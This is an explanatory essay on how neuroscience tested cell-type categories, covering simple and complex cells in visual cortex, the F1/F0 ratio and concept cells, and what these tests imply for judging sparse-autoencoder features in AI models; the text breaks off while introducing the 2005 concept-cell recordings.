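# How neuroscience tested its cell-type categories, and what the results mean for features in AI models

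## What cell types and AI features are, and what would confirm them

Neuroscientists have sorted neurons into kinds since the late nineteenth century, when the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal drew them cell by cell and grouped them by shape and position. Later researchers also sorted them by what they respond to, how they connect and which genes they switch on. The mouse brain has more than 5,000 types by gene expression alone, according to *Welcome to the second single-cell revolution*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter. More recently, researchers who study large AI models have taken up a similar job. They look inside a trained network for the units it uses to represent things, which they call features. In both fields, sorting software will nearly always return a list of kinds, so the difficulty is showing that those kinds would exist without the software.

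### Neurons, spikes and tuning

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons at contact points called synapses. When those signals push the voltage across its membrane past a threshold, the neuron sends a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond, to the cells it contacts. One neuron's spikes look much alike, so researchers mostly count them. The firing rate is the number of spikes per second, and it depends somewhat on how they are counted. For example, the modelling paper *Geometry of population activity in spiking networks with low-rank structure* turns spike times into a continuous rate with a 100-millisecond filter, and a shorter filter would give a more jagged curve.

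Tuning is the way a neuron's firing rate changes as something in the world changes. Selectivity is how strongly it responds to some inputs and not to others. Both are properties of single cells, and single cells can be ambiguous. Suppose an animal sees a bar that leans left or right and is either faint or strong, and two neurons respond with these firing rates:

| Bar | Neuron A | Neuron B | A − B | A + B |
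|---|---|---|---|---|
| faint, left | 20 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| strong, left | 40 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| faint, right | 10 | 20 | −10 | 30 |
| strong, right | 20 | 40 | −20 | 60 |

If A fires at 20, the bar could be a faint one leaning left or a strong one leaning right, and A's firing rate alone can't distinguish them. With B's rate as well, the sign of the difference between the two rates gives the tilt, and their sum gives the strength. This is a population code, in which the joint activity of several neurons carries information that may not be readable from any single neuron.

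The example also shows how a cell can get a misleading name. A researcher who used only strong bars would call A a "left-tilt cell", and one who varied only the strength would call it a "contrast cell". Both would have measured correctly, but A responds to a combination of variables, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity, and each label names only the variable the researcher changed.

### Two ways to sort neurons

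Some categories are based on a cell's gene expression, shape or wiring. To sort by gene expression, researchers separate tissue into single cells, measure which of thousands of genes each cell is expressing, and use software to group cells with similar readings. To sort by shape or wiring, they trace each cell's branches and synapses in microscope images. In the 2022 review *What is a cell type and how to define it?*, Zeng gives gene expression the leading role because evolution produced cell types and the genome encodes them. Zeng adds that gene expression can be measured in millions of cells, while activity recordings do not yet provide complete, unbiased coverage of the brain. But Zeng also holds that a definition means little until researchers link it to what the cells do.

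Other categories are based on what a cell responds to. Place cells, in a brain region called the hippocampus, fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Researchers identify them by observing their activity as the animal moves around, not by their shape. Functional categories like this can be less permanent than cell types. The Transmitter's *From genes to dynamics* describes how individual place cells' responses to the same environment drift over time, even while the population as a whole keeps carrying the same information.

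Gene expression also changes with the time of day, hormones, injury and the cell's own recent activity, so a cluster of cells with similar readings may be a distinct type, or it may be cells of one type that share a temporary state.

Nearly all labels in AI research are functional. People name the neurons in a language model after the text that activates them. The neurons in one layer typically share the same construction and differ only in the strengths of their connections, so no equivalent of a gene reading could sort them independently of those connections.

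### Directions and sparse autoencoders

An AI neuron is much simpler than a biological one. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds the results and passes the total through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is a single number called its activation. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the activations at one place in the network for one token form an activation vector. The pair of firing rates in the table is a vector of this kind with two entries, while a language model's activation vectors have thousands.

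A direction assigns a weight to each entry of such a vector. A − B is the direction (1, −1), and A + B is (1, 1). A single neuron is also a direction, with a weight of one on itself and zero on everything else. Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, that the hidden units of a model's MLP layers each pass separately through the fixed function, so the computation treats them as distinct. In the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, nothing singles out the individual entries, so one could rotate the axes without changing what the model computes.

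Many AI neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. If that is right, researchers have to find those directions to identify the features.

The standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a second network, which researchers train on activation vectors collected from one place in the model. Its first half, the encoder, turns the vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each position in the list is a latent, and each latent has its own direction in the original space. The second half, the decoder, multiplies every latent's number by its direction and adds up the results, and the total should come out close to the original vector. In its basic form, training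 minimises

$$\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where *h* is the activation vector, *z* the list of latent values, *D* the dictionary of directions, and λ the price of activity. The first term punishes a poor reconstruction and the second punishes large latent values, which pushes most of them to zero. For the middle layers of a model the list is commonly four to eight times as long as the vector. Training usually also holds each direction at length one, since otherwise the SAE could lengthen the directions, shrink the latent values to match, and escape the penalty without becoming any sparser.

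The penalty also shrinks values that should be large, so some newer designs omit it. A Top-k SAE, for example, keeps the *k* largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero, with *k* often between 32 and 150.

In the bar example, all four pairs of firing rates are multiples of two directions, (2, 1) for left and (1, 2) for right, so an SAE with those two latents needs only one of them at a time. A strong left bar is 20 times (2, 1). Describing it by the sum and difference of the rates takes two numbers, 60 and 20. Both descriptions reconstruct the data perfectly. But with all directions scaled to length one, the penalty before multiplying by λ is about 45 for the left/right description and about 57 for the sum and difference, so training favours left/right.

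Latents have no names at first, so researchers gather the passages that activate a latent most strongly, and a person or another language model writes down what the passages have in common.

### What "feature" means

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list four things that interpretability papers have meant by "feature": a single neuron, a direction, an element of an SAE's dictionary, and a node in a circuit (a subnetwork that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour). Their own definition is purely geometric and covers any subspace of a representation, whether or not the subspace means anything. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word only for SAE units.

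Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a feature's activation to predict the presence of some concept and to have a causal effect on it. A latent with a convincing label that nobody has yet switched off or turned up would be only a candidate feature.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) clears up a further confusion about features with a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle of a representation is the internal thing that represents, such as a neuron or a direction. The content is what it represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. "The model has a bridge feature" can be a claim about either, and evidence that a model registers bridges somewhere is not evidence that one particular latent is the vehicle. A broad definition of "feature" that covers most of this literature is a unit of representation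 that researchers claim a model uses, whatever form it takes.

### Five questions for any category

The same questions apply to a proposed cell type, a functional category and an AI feature:

1. Is the group separate from its neighbours, or is it a cut through a continuum?
2. Would the method also find it in a null model, meaning a system or data set without the claimed structure?
3. Does it reappear in another individual, whether that is another brain, another trained network or another run of the method?
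4. Do independent measurements agree on it?
5. Does the rest of the system use it?

A classifier, an algorithm that learns from labelled examples, can predict categories accurately even when no gap separates them. Beau (2025), in *Studying Neural Cell Types to Understand Neural Function*, imagines a sphere of evenly scattered data points, with one half labelled class 1 and the other class 2. A classifier can find the plane between the halves and sort new points correctly, although the points are as dense at the plane as elsewhere. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence for separate cell types, and a shortage of cells in between would be better evidence. Even with very detailed data, where to draw the line can be a matter of judgement. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, which sorted fly neurons by shape and wiring, calls the exact boundary between types "inherently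 subjective" and says later revisions are likely.

The same sphere serves as a null model. If a common clustering algorithm such as k-means is given the points without their labels and set to find two groups, it will return two groups. Clustering real data carries the same risk on a larger scale because, as Zeng points out, gene-expression clusters can in theory be subdivided without end, and profiling more cells yields more clusters. In the mouse's primary visual cortex, the number of excitatory subtypes identified this way rose from 19 to 33 between 2016 and 2018. Yang, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *Identity crisis*, take this as a sign of some disarray. Part of the rise may well reflect better resolution, and a null model is one way to find out how much. In AI research, Joshi and colleagues similarly warn that the scores researchers use to grade automatic descriptions of features can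 be high even on random structure.

Yang and colleagues also ran a demanding test of whether types reappear. They grew neurons from the cortex of newborn mice in a dish for 14 days, without the surrounding brain. Eight automatic methods then assigned each cell to a known subclass by comparing its gene expression with reference data from 14-day-old mice. The methods largely agreed on clusters containing 80 per cent of the cells, and all the major subclasses were present. Two populations could not be matched confidently to any subclass. Their marker genes were weak, possibly because growing in a dish had put the cells into an unusual state. The cultured cells also gave poorer sequencing data than the reference, which alone could make matches less certain. For SAEs, the simplest version of this test is to train again from a different seed, the number that fixes the random starting point, and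 see which latents reappear.

The cerebellum shows how measurements can disagree. Cajal divided the small inhibitory neurons of its outer layer into basket cells and stellate cells by their shape and location. More recent observations suggested a gradient of shapes, so researchers merged the two types. Studies of gene expression then found two types, but according to Beau, these were not Cajal's two. Beau's own recordings of the cells' electrical waveforms also seem to yield two groups, but agreement on the number of groups doesn't establish agreement on which cells belong together.

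The retina is a favorable case because groupings of its cells by genes, shape and function agree very well. *A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex* treats such agreement as strong validation of types first defined by their molecules. The agreement validates those types only if the second measurement was not used to define them.

Use is the hardest to establish, because an experimenter can subtract B from A and read off the tilt of the bar even if nothing in the animal performs the subtraction. Researchers usually test for use by intervening. They remove a component to see whether a behaviour needs it, and activate it, or leave it to work alone, to see whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. For AI models, Barez and colleagues recommend ablating a component (switching it off), comparing the effect with that of ablating random components of the same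 size, and checking that unrelated behaviours survive. The random comparison matters because any damage tends to make a network perform worse.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the limits of even a clean result with a model that refuses certain requests. If changing some activations changes how often the model refuses, that shows an effect under the conditions tested, but not that those activations are *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for untested prompts.

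### Whether there is a unit to sort

Cells have a large advantage over learned features because each has a membrane that marks its boundary. Two anatomists who disagree about whether a neuron is a basket cell or a stellate cell can still point at the same cell, even if both are wrong about its type. The design of a network also fixes where each AI neuron begins and ends. But a latent exists because someone trained an SAE with a particular dictionary size and penalty, so researchers need a reason to think it is one thing before they ask what kind of feature it is.

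A good reconstruction does not supply that reason. In the example of the bars, "left bar, strength 20" and "tilt plus contrast" fit the firing rates equally well. The SAE uses the first because it has a lower penalty, which is not evidence about what the animal's brain does. The problem is worse in real dictionaries. Barez and colleagues note that when the directions in a dictionary overlap heavily, several different sparse combinations can produce the same activation vector, and they think heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models. The latents also depend on the size of the dictionary. A latent that responds to "bank" in a small SAE may split into latents for investment banks and river banks in a larger one.

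Williams and colleagues doubt that this splitting is a defect. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the true decomposition of an animal, and coarse and fine dictionaries may likewise serve different purposes. That seems right, but organs and molecules each pass their own tests. Williams and colleagues would also judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. A latent supported only by a low reconstruction error and a plausible label has not yet met that standard.

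Neuroscience partly shares this problem. When researchers study population codes instead of individual cells, they name a pattern across many neurons, and a pattern such as A − B has no membrane to mark its boundary either.

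## Simple and complex cells in visual cortex

Simple cells and complex cells are two functional categories of neuron in the primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. Hubel and Wiesel introduced the categories in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), after recording from single cells in cats, and researchers still sort V1 neurons this way. A numerical index of the difference between the two types showed two separate peaks across cells, which for a time made the division look unusually secure. Later work showed that the index can produce the same two peaks even when the cells vary continuously, with no gap between the types.

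### The original criteria and the proposed wiring

A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual scene where a stimulus can change its firing. In a simple cell, this field splits into ON regions, where a bright stimulus raises the firing rate, and OFF regions, where a dark one does. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* gives the remaining criteria for a simple cell: stimuli within one region add to each other's effect, stimuli in opposite regions counteract each other, and an experimenter who has mapped the regions can predict the cell's response to a new pattern by adding up their contributions. Most simple cells respond best to an edge or bar at a particular angle.

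Complex cells also respond to edges at a preferred tilt, but their responses depend much less on exactly where the edge falls or which side of it is bright. Hubel and Wiesel listed criteria for simple cells but gave no matching list for complex cells. *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor* describes complex cells as those that failed the tests for simple cells. A category defined this way can easily include several types of cell, and in the 1980s Spitzer and Hochstein argued that the responses they recorded needed more than two classes.

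The two kinds of response plausibly serve different purposes. In *An egalitarian network model for the emergence of simple and complex cells*, Tao, Shelley and colleagues (2004) point out that a simple cell can signal which side of an edge is brighter, which the brain needs to represent surfaces. A complex cell responds nearly the same way whichever side is brighter, so it can't carry that information, but it responds to texture.

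Hubel and Wiesel also proposed a circuit. The eye's signals reach V1 through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus whose cells respond to small spots of light or dark. In their proposal, a simple cell is excited by several relay cells whose receptive fields lie in a row, so a bar along that row activates them together and makes the simple cell fire. A complex cell receives input from many simple cells that prefer the same tilt but differ in the position of their ON and OFF regions. Whichever side of an edge is light, some of those simple cells will fire and make the complex cell fire too.

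Under this proposal, the categories describe cells' places in a circuit as well as their responses. If it is right, simple and complex cells occupy two successive stages, and one would expect a real gap between them.

### The F1/F0 ratio

Mapping by hand depends partly on judgement, so later researchers looked for a numerical index. They showed the animal a drifting grating, a pattern of alternating light and dark bars that moves across the receptive field. A simple cell fires when a bright bar covers an ON region and stops when a dark bar replaces it, so its firing rate rises and falls once for each pair of bars that passes. A complex cell's firing rate rises and stays roughly steady.

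The index is the ratio of F1 to F0. F0 is the mean firing rate during the grating, usually minus the rate during a blank screen. F1 is the amplitude of the part of the response that rises and falls at the grating's temporal frequency. A cell with an F0 of 10 spikes per second and an F1 of 16 has a ratio of 1.6, and one with an F0 of 30 and an F1 of 6 has a ratio of 0.2. By convention, cells with a ratio above 1 are simple and cells with a ratio below 1 are complex.

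The ratio also has a ceiling. F1 is twice the average of the firing rate multiplied by a cosine wave. A cosine never exceeds one and a firing rate is never negative, so F1 cannot be more than twice F0. Cells that fire in brief bursts come close to that limit of 2. (Subtracting a high blank-screen rate can push the figure over it.)

In 1991 Skottun and colleagues gathered measurements from several laboratories and found two peaks in the distribution of the ratio in both cats and monkeys. Mata and Ringach (2005) write in *Spatial Overlap of ON and OFF Subregions and Its Relation to Response* that the 1991 study also showed that labels from the ratio agreed very well with labels from hand mapping, and that many researchers took the two peaks as sufficient proof of two classes. The same pattern appears in the 37 neurons that *Binocular Neurons in Parastriate Cortex* reports from area 18, the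 neighbouring visual area in the cat. The 17 complex cells clustered between 0.2 and 0.6, and the 20 simple cells between 1.6 and 2.0.

### How one population can produce two peaks

Mechler and Ringach challenged this inference in 2002. They argued that the two peaks could arise because spike counts leave out changes in a neuron's voltage below the firing threshold.

The simplest version of the argument treats the voltage during a drifting grating as a cosine wave. Let *m* be the average voltage measured from the threshold, so that it is negative when the average lies below threshold, and let *a* be the size of the swing around that average. If the firing rate is proportional to whatever rises above the threshold, then

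$$r(t) = [\,m + a\cos\omega t\,]_+$$

where the brackets with a plus sign replace negative values with zero.

When *m* is at least as large as *a*, the voltage never drops below threshold. The mean rate is *m*, the modulation is *a*, and the ratio is just *a/m*, which is at most 1. When *m* is smaller than that, the threshold cuts off the bottom of the wave. The cell now fires only for part of each cycle, up to an angle θ on either side of the peak, where cos θ = −*m/a*. Integrating over that part gives

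$$\frac{F_1}{F_0} = \frac{\theta - \sin\theta\cos\theta}{\sin\theta - \theta\cos\theta}$$

At *m* = *a*, θ is π and the ratio is 1. At *m* = 0, the cell fires for half of each cycle and the ratio is π/2, or about 1.57. As *m* falls towards −*a*, only the tip of the wave crosses the threshold and the ratio approaches 2. Below −*a*, the cell doesn't fire at all.

The important thing is how fast the ratio changes between these points. It changes fastest at *m* = *a*, which is where it equals 1, and more slowly on both sides. Cells whose inputs are close to that point therefore end up spread thinly over a wide range of ratios, while cells further away bunch together. Suppose that *m/a* varies across a population along an ordinary bell curve with its one peak at 1 and a standard deviation of 2. About 16 per cent of the cells never fire, and the rest divide up as follows:

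| F1/F0 | Values of *m/a* that produce it | Share of firing cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | above 4 | 8% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 2 to 4 | 29% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1.33 to 2 | 15% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1 to 1.33 | 8% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 0.63 to 1 | 9% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 0.15 to 0.63 | 11% |
| 1.5 to 1.75 | −0.40 to 0.15 | 11% |
| 1.75 to 2 | −1 to −0.40 | 10% |

The most typical cell in this population has a ratio of exactly 1, but the distribution of ratios dips around 1 and has a peak on each side. A researcher who saw only the right-hand column could easily conclude that there were two kinds of cell, with a few in between.

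The threshold produces only the peak at the high end. It stops the ratio from growing towards infinity as *m* approaches zero, so the simple cells cluster below 2. The peak at the low end comes from dividing by the mean, which puts every cell with *m/a* above 2 into the range below 0.5. The threshold doesn't affect those cells. The second peak in this example is much lower than the one in many recordings. The calculation shows that two peaks need not mean two populations, but it can't show whether an actual brain has one population or two.

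### Measuring below the threshold

To find that out, researchers had to measure the cell's voltage, or membrane potential, directly. An electrode inside the cell records it continuously, including the part that never leads to a spike. After removing the spikes, an experimenter can compute the same ratio from the voltage by dividing its swing at the grating's frequency (V1) by its mean rise above the blank-screen level (V0). If there are two kinds of cell with different inputs, the distribution of voltage ratios should also have two peaks. It may well have only one if the peaks in the spike ratio come from the spike threshold and the arithmetic.

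Priebe, Ferster and colleagues published this comparison in 2004, using recordings from cat V1. The distribution of the spike ratio had two peaks, while that of the voltage ratio had one peak with a long tail. Mata and Ringach regard the result as experimental confirmation of the 2002 argument. Tao and colleagues describe the same broad, single-peaked distribution of the voltage ratio in 168 cat neurons, citing measurements that Ferster's group had not yet published.

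The threshold can magnify the difference between two similar cells, as a hypothetical pair shows. Both cells have a threshold 10 millivolts above rest and a voltage that swings by 8 millivolts in each direction. The first has an average voltage 14 millivolts above rest and the second 20, so their voltage ratios are 0.57 and 0.40. Their spike ratios, from the formula above, are about 1.32 and 0.80. A modest difference in average input therefore puts them in separate categories. Recordings from mouse V1 include a real pair much like this, which had similar voltage responses at higher contrasts but opposite labels.

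A single peak in the voltage distribution doesn't prove there is only one population. Two bell curves of equal size and width merge into a single peak if their centres are less than two standard deviations apart, and measurement noise widens every curve. The intracellular result removed the main evidence for a gap but didn't rule one out.

### Other ways to measure the receptive field

A defender of the two classes could reply that Hubel and Wiesel looked at whether a cell's ON and OFF regions overlap, not at F1/F0. The classes may be distinct in the layout of the receptive field even if the ratio is misleading. Kagan and colleagues strengthened this objection in 2003 by reporting no significant correlation between the ratio and the overlap of the regions in awake monkeys.

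Mata and Ringach tested it with recordings from 300 neurons in V1 of anaesthetised macaques. They flashed small bright and dark dots at random positions and mapped each neuron's responses to bright dots (ON) and dark dots (OFF) separately. They then computed five measures of how closely the two maps matched. One was an index Dean and Tolhurst introduced for cats in 1983, which is near zero when the maps are the same and near one when they are opposite. Another was the correlation between the maps, and a third was the distance between the centres of the ON and OFF regions divided by their average size.

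The distributions of Dean and Tolhurst's index and of the correlation both had two clear peaks, and two other measures showed weaker signs of two peaks. The distribution of the distance between the ON and OFF regions had only one. This fits poorly with the classical view, since distance is probably the most direct translation of what Hubel and Wiesel described. However, the researchers could compute the distance only for cells with both kinds of region, so it left out cells with just one.

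The two-peaked measures have a flaw similar to that of F1/F0. The correlation between a neuron's dark-dot and bright-dot maps compares their shapes and ignores their sizes, so a tiny change in a weak response can move a cell from one end of the scale to the other. Suppose a neuron responds to dark dots with a strength of 100 and hardly at all to bright dots in the same place. The correlation is +1, the value for a perfect complex cell, if the weak response is +5 everywhere in the map, but −1, the value for a perfect simple cell, if it is −5. Mata and Ringach show two real neurons dominated by their dark-dot response. The correlation was −0.56 for the neuron with a slightly negative bright-dot map and 0.18 for the one with a slightly positive map.

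They call this effect a "nonlinear ruler". To avoid it, they multiplied the correlation by the size of the smaller map relative to the larger. The imaginary neuron above would then get +0.05 or −0.05. With this measure, the 300 neurons formed one broad peak slightly above zero. This measure also has a complication, because the apparent strength of a suppressed response can depend on how many dots are on the screen at once. Mata and Ringach saw little change in the few cells they checked at several dot densities, and say that more data are needed.

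They also built a null model of 250 simulated cells with no classes among them. Each cell's receptive field combined one ON unit and one OFF unit, with weights that varied smoothly from cell to cell and a separation drawn from the single-peaked distances in the real data. The single peak in distance was therefore built into the model, but the four other measures came out two-peaked. The measures also correlated with one another much as they did in the real neurons.

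Agreement between indices shows that "simple" and "complex" describe something real about receptive fields, but it is little evidence of a gap between the two classes, because indices that all track one continuous variable would agree just as well as indices that track two classes. Dean and Tolhurst's paper is sometimes cited as a defence of the two classes because it showed that the overlap of the regions and the F1/F0 ratio vary together. Mata and Ringach instead describe it as an early critique of the classification. Contrary to Kagan and colleagues, they also found that all the overlap measures in their own data correlated with the ratio, with the strongest correlation at −0.61.

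### What happens when the contrast changes

Experimenters normally classify each cell using a high-contrast grating adjusted to suit it. If the label describes a kind of cell, the label should stay the same with a lower-contrast grating.

*Complex Cells Increase Their Phase Sensitivity at Low Contrasts and Following Adaptation* reports that cells classified as complex at full contrast had higher ratios when the contrast was lowered, and many of those ratios rose above 1. This change was especially common in layer 4, one of the layers that receive input from the thalamus. Cells classified as simple at full contrast stayed simple.

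A fixed threshold would produce this one-way change. In the second invented cell above, halving the contrast might halve both the average voltage and the swing, to 10 and 4 millivolts. The voltage ratio stays at 0.40, but the threshold is still 10 millivolts, so *m* is now zero and the spike ratio rises from 0.80 to 1.57. Lowering the contrast raises the spike ratio of any such cell, so a ratio that starts above 1 cannot fall below it.

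But this can't be the whole explanation, because it requires the voltage ratio to stay the same when contrast changes. Whole-cell recordings, which measure the voltage inside a neuron through a glass pipette, tested this in anaesthetised mice. Among complex cells, the average voltage ratio rose from 0.62 at high contrast to 1.09 at low contrast. At low contrast, these cells were receiving a different mixture of inputs, and the threshold was also hiding more of that mixture. For simple cells, the change was not statistically significant.

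The same recordings are relevant to Hubel and Wiesel's circuit. If a complex cell simply added up the output of many simple cells, the balance among those inputs would shift a little as the grating got fainter, because simple cells reach their maximum response at different contrasts. The researchers calculated that this shift could change the voltage ratio by less than 0.1, but they measured changes of more than 0.45. They favour a circuit in which cortical cells excite one another and amplify the signal, with more amplification when the stimulus is strong.

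"Complex" describes how some cells behave under a particular stimulus, so anyone comparing labels between studies has to know the stimulus contrast each study used.

### Circuits that produce both kinds

In 1999 Chance, Nelson and Abbott had already simulated such an amplifying circuit, a network in which cortical cells excite each other. Cells behaved like simple cells when these connections were weak and like complex cells when they were strong. They suggested that the two categories are the extremes of one basic circuit. In their main model, though, separate simple cells supplied the network's input.

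Tao and colleagues removed even that separation. They simulated about 4,000 neurons in a square millimetre of layer 4 of macaque V1, all connected to their neighbours by the same rules. The number of thalamic relay cells exciting each neuron varied at random from 0 to 30. Neurons with fewer thalamic inputs received stronger excitation from other cortical neurons, so each neuron's total excitation stayed roughly constant.

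A neuron with many thalamic inputs takes on their sensitivity to the position of the bars and behaves like a simple cell. A neuron with few is driven mainly by its neighbours. These prefer different bar positions, so the summed input from hundreds of them hardly varies as the bars move, and the neuron behaves like a complex cell. Inhibition from the network cancels responses that would otherwise make the simple cells less simple. Most neurons receive some of both kinds of excitation, and their behaviour falls between the two types.

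The model's spike ratios had two peaks, while its voltage ratios had one. When the researchers changed the wiring so that half the neurons had thalamic input and the other half had none, the voltage ratios also had two obvious peaks. This control shows that two sharply different groups of inputs would have been visible in the voltage, at least in a network like this one. Tao and colleagues conclude that a strict version of Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy predicts two peaks in the voltage, which experiments have not found.

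That conclusion depends heavily on the word "strict". *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex* describes a more recent simulation with two layers, in which most layer 4 cells were simple and most cells in layers 2 and 3 were complex, as in real cats. The distribution of voltage ratios pooled over both layers still had only one peak. Stages of processing can therefore differ without producing a gap in this index.

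None of these models shows how V1 is wired. *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* criticises the two recurrent models as underconstrained, because they leave out things that complex cells are known to do, such as responding to small differences between the two eyes' images. This criticism seems fair if the models are treated as theories of vision. It matters less for whether simple and complex cells are separate classes, because there the models only need to show that one circuit could produce both kinds of response.

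### Evidence about the actual connections

Hubel and Wiesel's wiring has two steps, and the evidence is good for the first, from the thalamus to simple cells, but weaker for the second. *Inhibition, Spike Threshold, and Stimulus Selectivity in Primary Visual Cortex* (Priebe and Ferster, 2008) reviews the support for the first step in cats. Simple cells are found in layers 4 and 6, where the thalamic fibres end, and most of them receive direct connections from relay cells. These connections also match in polarity, with ON relay cells connecting where the simple cell has an ON region and OFF relay cells where it has an OFF region. When researchers silenced the cortex by cooling it or stimulating it electrically, the remaining input to a cell, most of it from the thalamus, kept a similar preference for tilt.

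If the second step, from simple to complex cells, is strictly hierarchical, simple cells should receive input that depends on the position and polarity of the stimulus, not the position-independent input characteristic of complex cells. Researchers can test this by recording from inside a single neuron.

For *Hidden Complexity of Synaptic Receptive Fields in Cat V1* (2014), Fournier, Monier and colleagues recorded the membrane potential of 38 cat neurons while showing the cats a rapidly changing grid of black, white and grey squares. They split each neuron's response mathematically into two parts. One part added up the grid squares, each with a fixed weight, as an ideal simple cell would. The other part squared the outputs of several filters, so that a pattern and its negative had the same effect, as in a complex cell.

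Simple and complex cells both had a simple part and a complex-like part. Even simple cells in layers 4 and 6 received varied complex-like contributions, some excitatory and some inhibitory, whose preferred tilt and bar width differed from those of the simple part. The relative weight of the two parts determined whether a cell was labeled simple or complex, and complex cells did not have a richer set of complex-like inputs. The sample was small, at 38 neurons, and a mathematical component of a response need not correspond to a particular set of synapses. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a one-way hierarchy and is close to what a mixed circuit like that of Tao and colleagues would produce.

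A more direct test would trace the synapses between cells whose responses are known, for instance in the mouse visual cortex connectome. To support the hierarchy, it would have to show that simple cells supply most of the complex cells' drive and that connections in the other direction are weak. Finding that some simple cells contact complex cells would not be enough, since every model here allows for that.

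### How much of the distinction is left

Much of what Hubel and Wiesel described has held up. Cells at the simple and complex ends of the range differ greatly, and the difference appears in more than one kind of measurement. *Non-linearity of spatial integration varies across layers of primary visual cortex* (2025) classified cells both by their response to drifting gratings and by mapping their receptive fields, and the two methods gave the same labels. The second method measured rises in membrane potential in response to bright and dark stimuli, so the spike threshold alone can't explain the match. Simple cells are also more common in the cortical layers that receive thalamic input. A cell's position is independent of these response measurements, but a gradual change in the amount of thalamic input would produce this pattern as readily as two distinct types would.

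One could also argue that the threshold supports the two classes, because other neurons receive a cell's spikes and not its membrane potential. If the spikes fall into two groups, then perhaps there really are two groups for the rest of the brain. This argument has some force, because the threshold is part of the neuron and not an experimental error. But neurons don't receive F1/F0 ratios either, and the experimenter's software produces the lower of the two peaks when it divides by the mean. The argument would need evidence that downstream neurons treat the two groups differently.

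Abbott and Chance published a reply to Mechler and Ringach in 2002. Mata and Ringach cite it as a different viewpoint on whether simple and complex cells are discrete populations, but they also list it with the models in which the two types emerge as the ends of a spectrum. If the second description is right, the two sides disagree less than the word "dichotomy" suggests, and mostly about whether the ends of a spectrum should have names.

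The labels "simple" and "complex" are probably useful in the way that "tall" and "short" are useful for people. A cell with a ratio of 1.8 will almost certainly be sensitive to the position of a bar, and a cell with a ratio of 0.2 will not, at least at high contrast. Cells at 0.95 and 1.05 get different labels by convention, but there may be no meaningful difference between them. Tao and colleagues compare their model with 308 macaque neurons, which the cut at 1 divides into 184 complex cells and 124 simple ones. They note that a large proportion were neither wholly simple nor wholly complex. For those neurons, the ratio and the contrast at which it was measured are more informative than the label.

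## Grandmother cells and concept cells

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one person or thing, such as someone's grandmother, in whatever form it appears. Concept cells are real neurons that come close to this description. Researchers have recorded them in patients' medial temporal lobes, a part of the brain that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and is important for memory. A concept cell may respond to very different photographs of one actress and even to her written name. It is much harder to establish that the cell responds only to her, because no experiment can show a patient everything they know.

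### Three versions of the idea

In Hubel and Wiesel's proposed circuit, cells with simple preferences feed cells with more complicated ones. With enough stages, this pattern could produce cells that each respond to a whole object. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski argued for such cells in 1967 and called them gnostic units. Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, credit him with the first explicit proposal of this kind.

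The better-known name came two years later from Jerome Lettvin, who told students at MIT a story about a fictional Russian neurosurgeon. As *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) retells it, the surgeon treats the hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint* by removing the brain cells that encode his mother. Portnoy still understands what a mother is but has lost every association with his own. Encouraged, the surgeon moves on to grandmother cells. Lettvin was mocking the idea, but the name spread in the 1970s. Few people knew the story behind it until the mid-1990s. Hubel and Wiesel doubted that such cells existed but admitted they had "no good alternative to offer".

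In 1972 Horace Barlow proposed a more moderate view in a paper on a "neuron doctrine" for perception. He suggested that at the higher levels of the brain, only a small proportion of neurons are active at any time, and each active one carries a lot of information. On this view, several cells can respond to each object, and none has to respond to that object alone.

People have used "grandmother cell" for at least three different claims:

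- **Single cell:** each concept has one neuron, which responds to nothing else.
- **Dedicated group:** each concept has many neurons, and each of those responds to that concept alone.
- **Sparse code:** each concept activates a small share of the neurons, and each neuron also responds to some other concepts.

The idea that a single cell represents each concept is mostly a straw man. If it were true, the death of one neuron could leave you unable to recognise your grandmother, and both Konorski and Lettvin assumed that each concept would have many cells. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist who defends grandmother cells, uses the term for a group of cells dedicated to one concept. As Thomas and French summarise this view, activity in any one of the group's cells would be enough to confirm that grandmother had walked into the room. The serious disagreement is therefore between dedicated groups and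 a sparse code, which are easy to confuse in a short experiment because a neuron that responds to one picture out of a hundred is consistent with both.

### The 2005 recordings

The evidence that revived the idea came from people with epilepsy that drugs could not control. Surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures started, choosing the positions only for medical reasons. Fine wires at the electrode tips also picked up the spikes of nearby neurons. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight such patients who were looking at pictures on a laptop.

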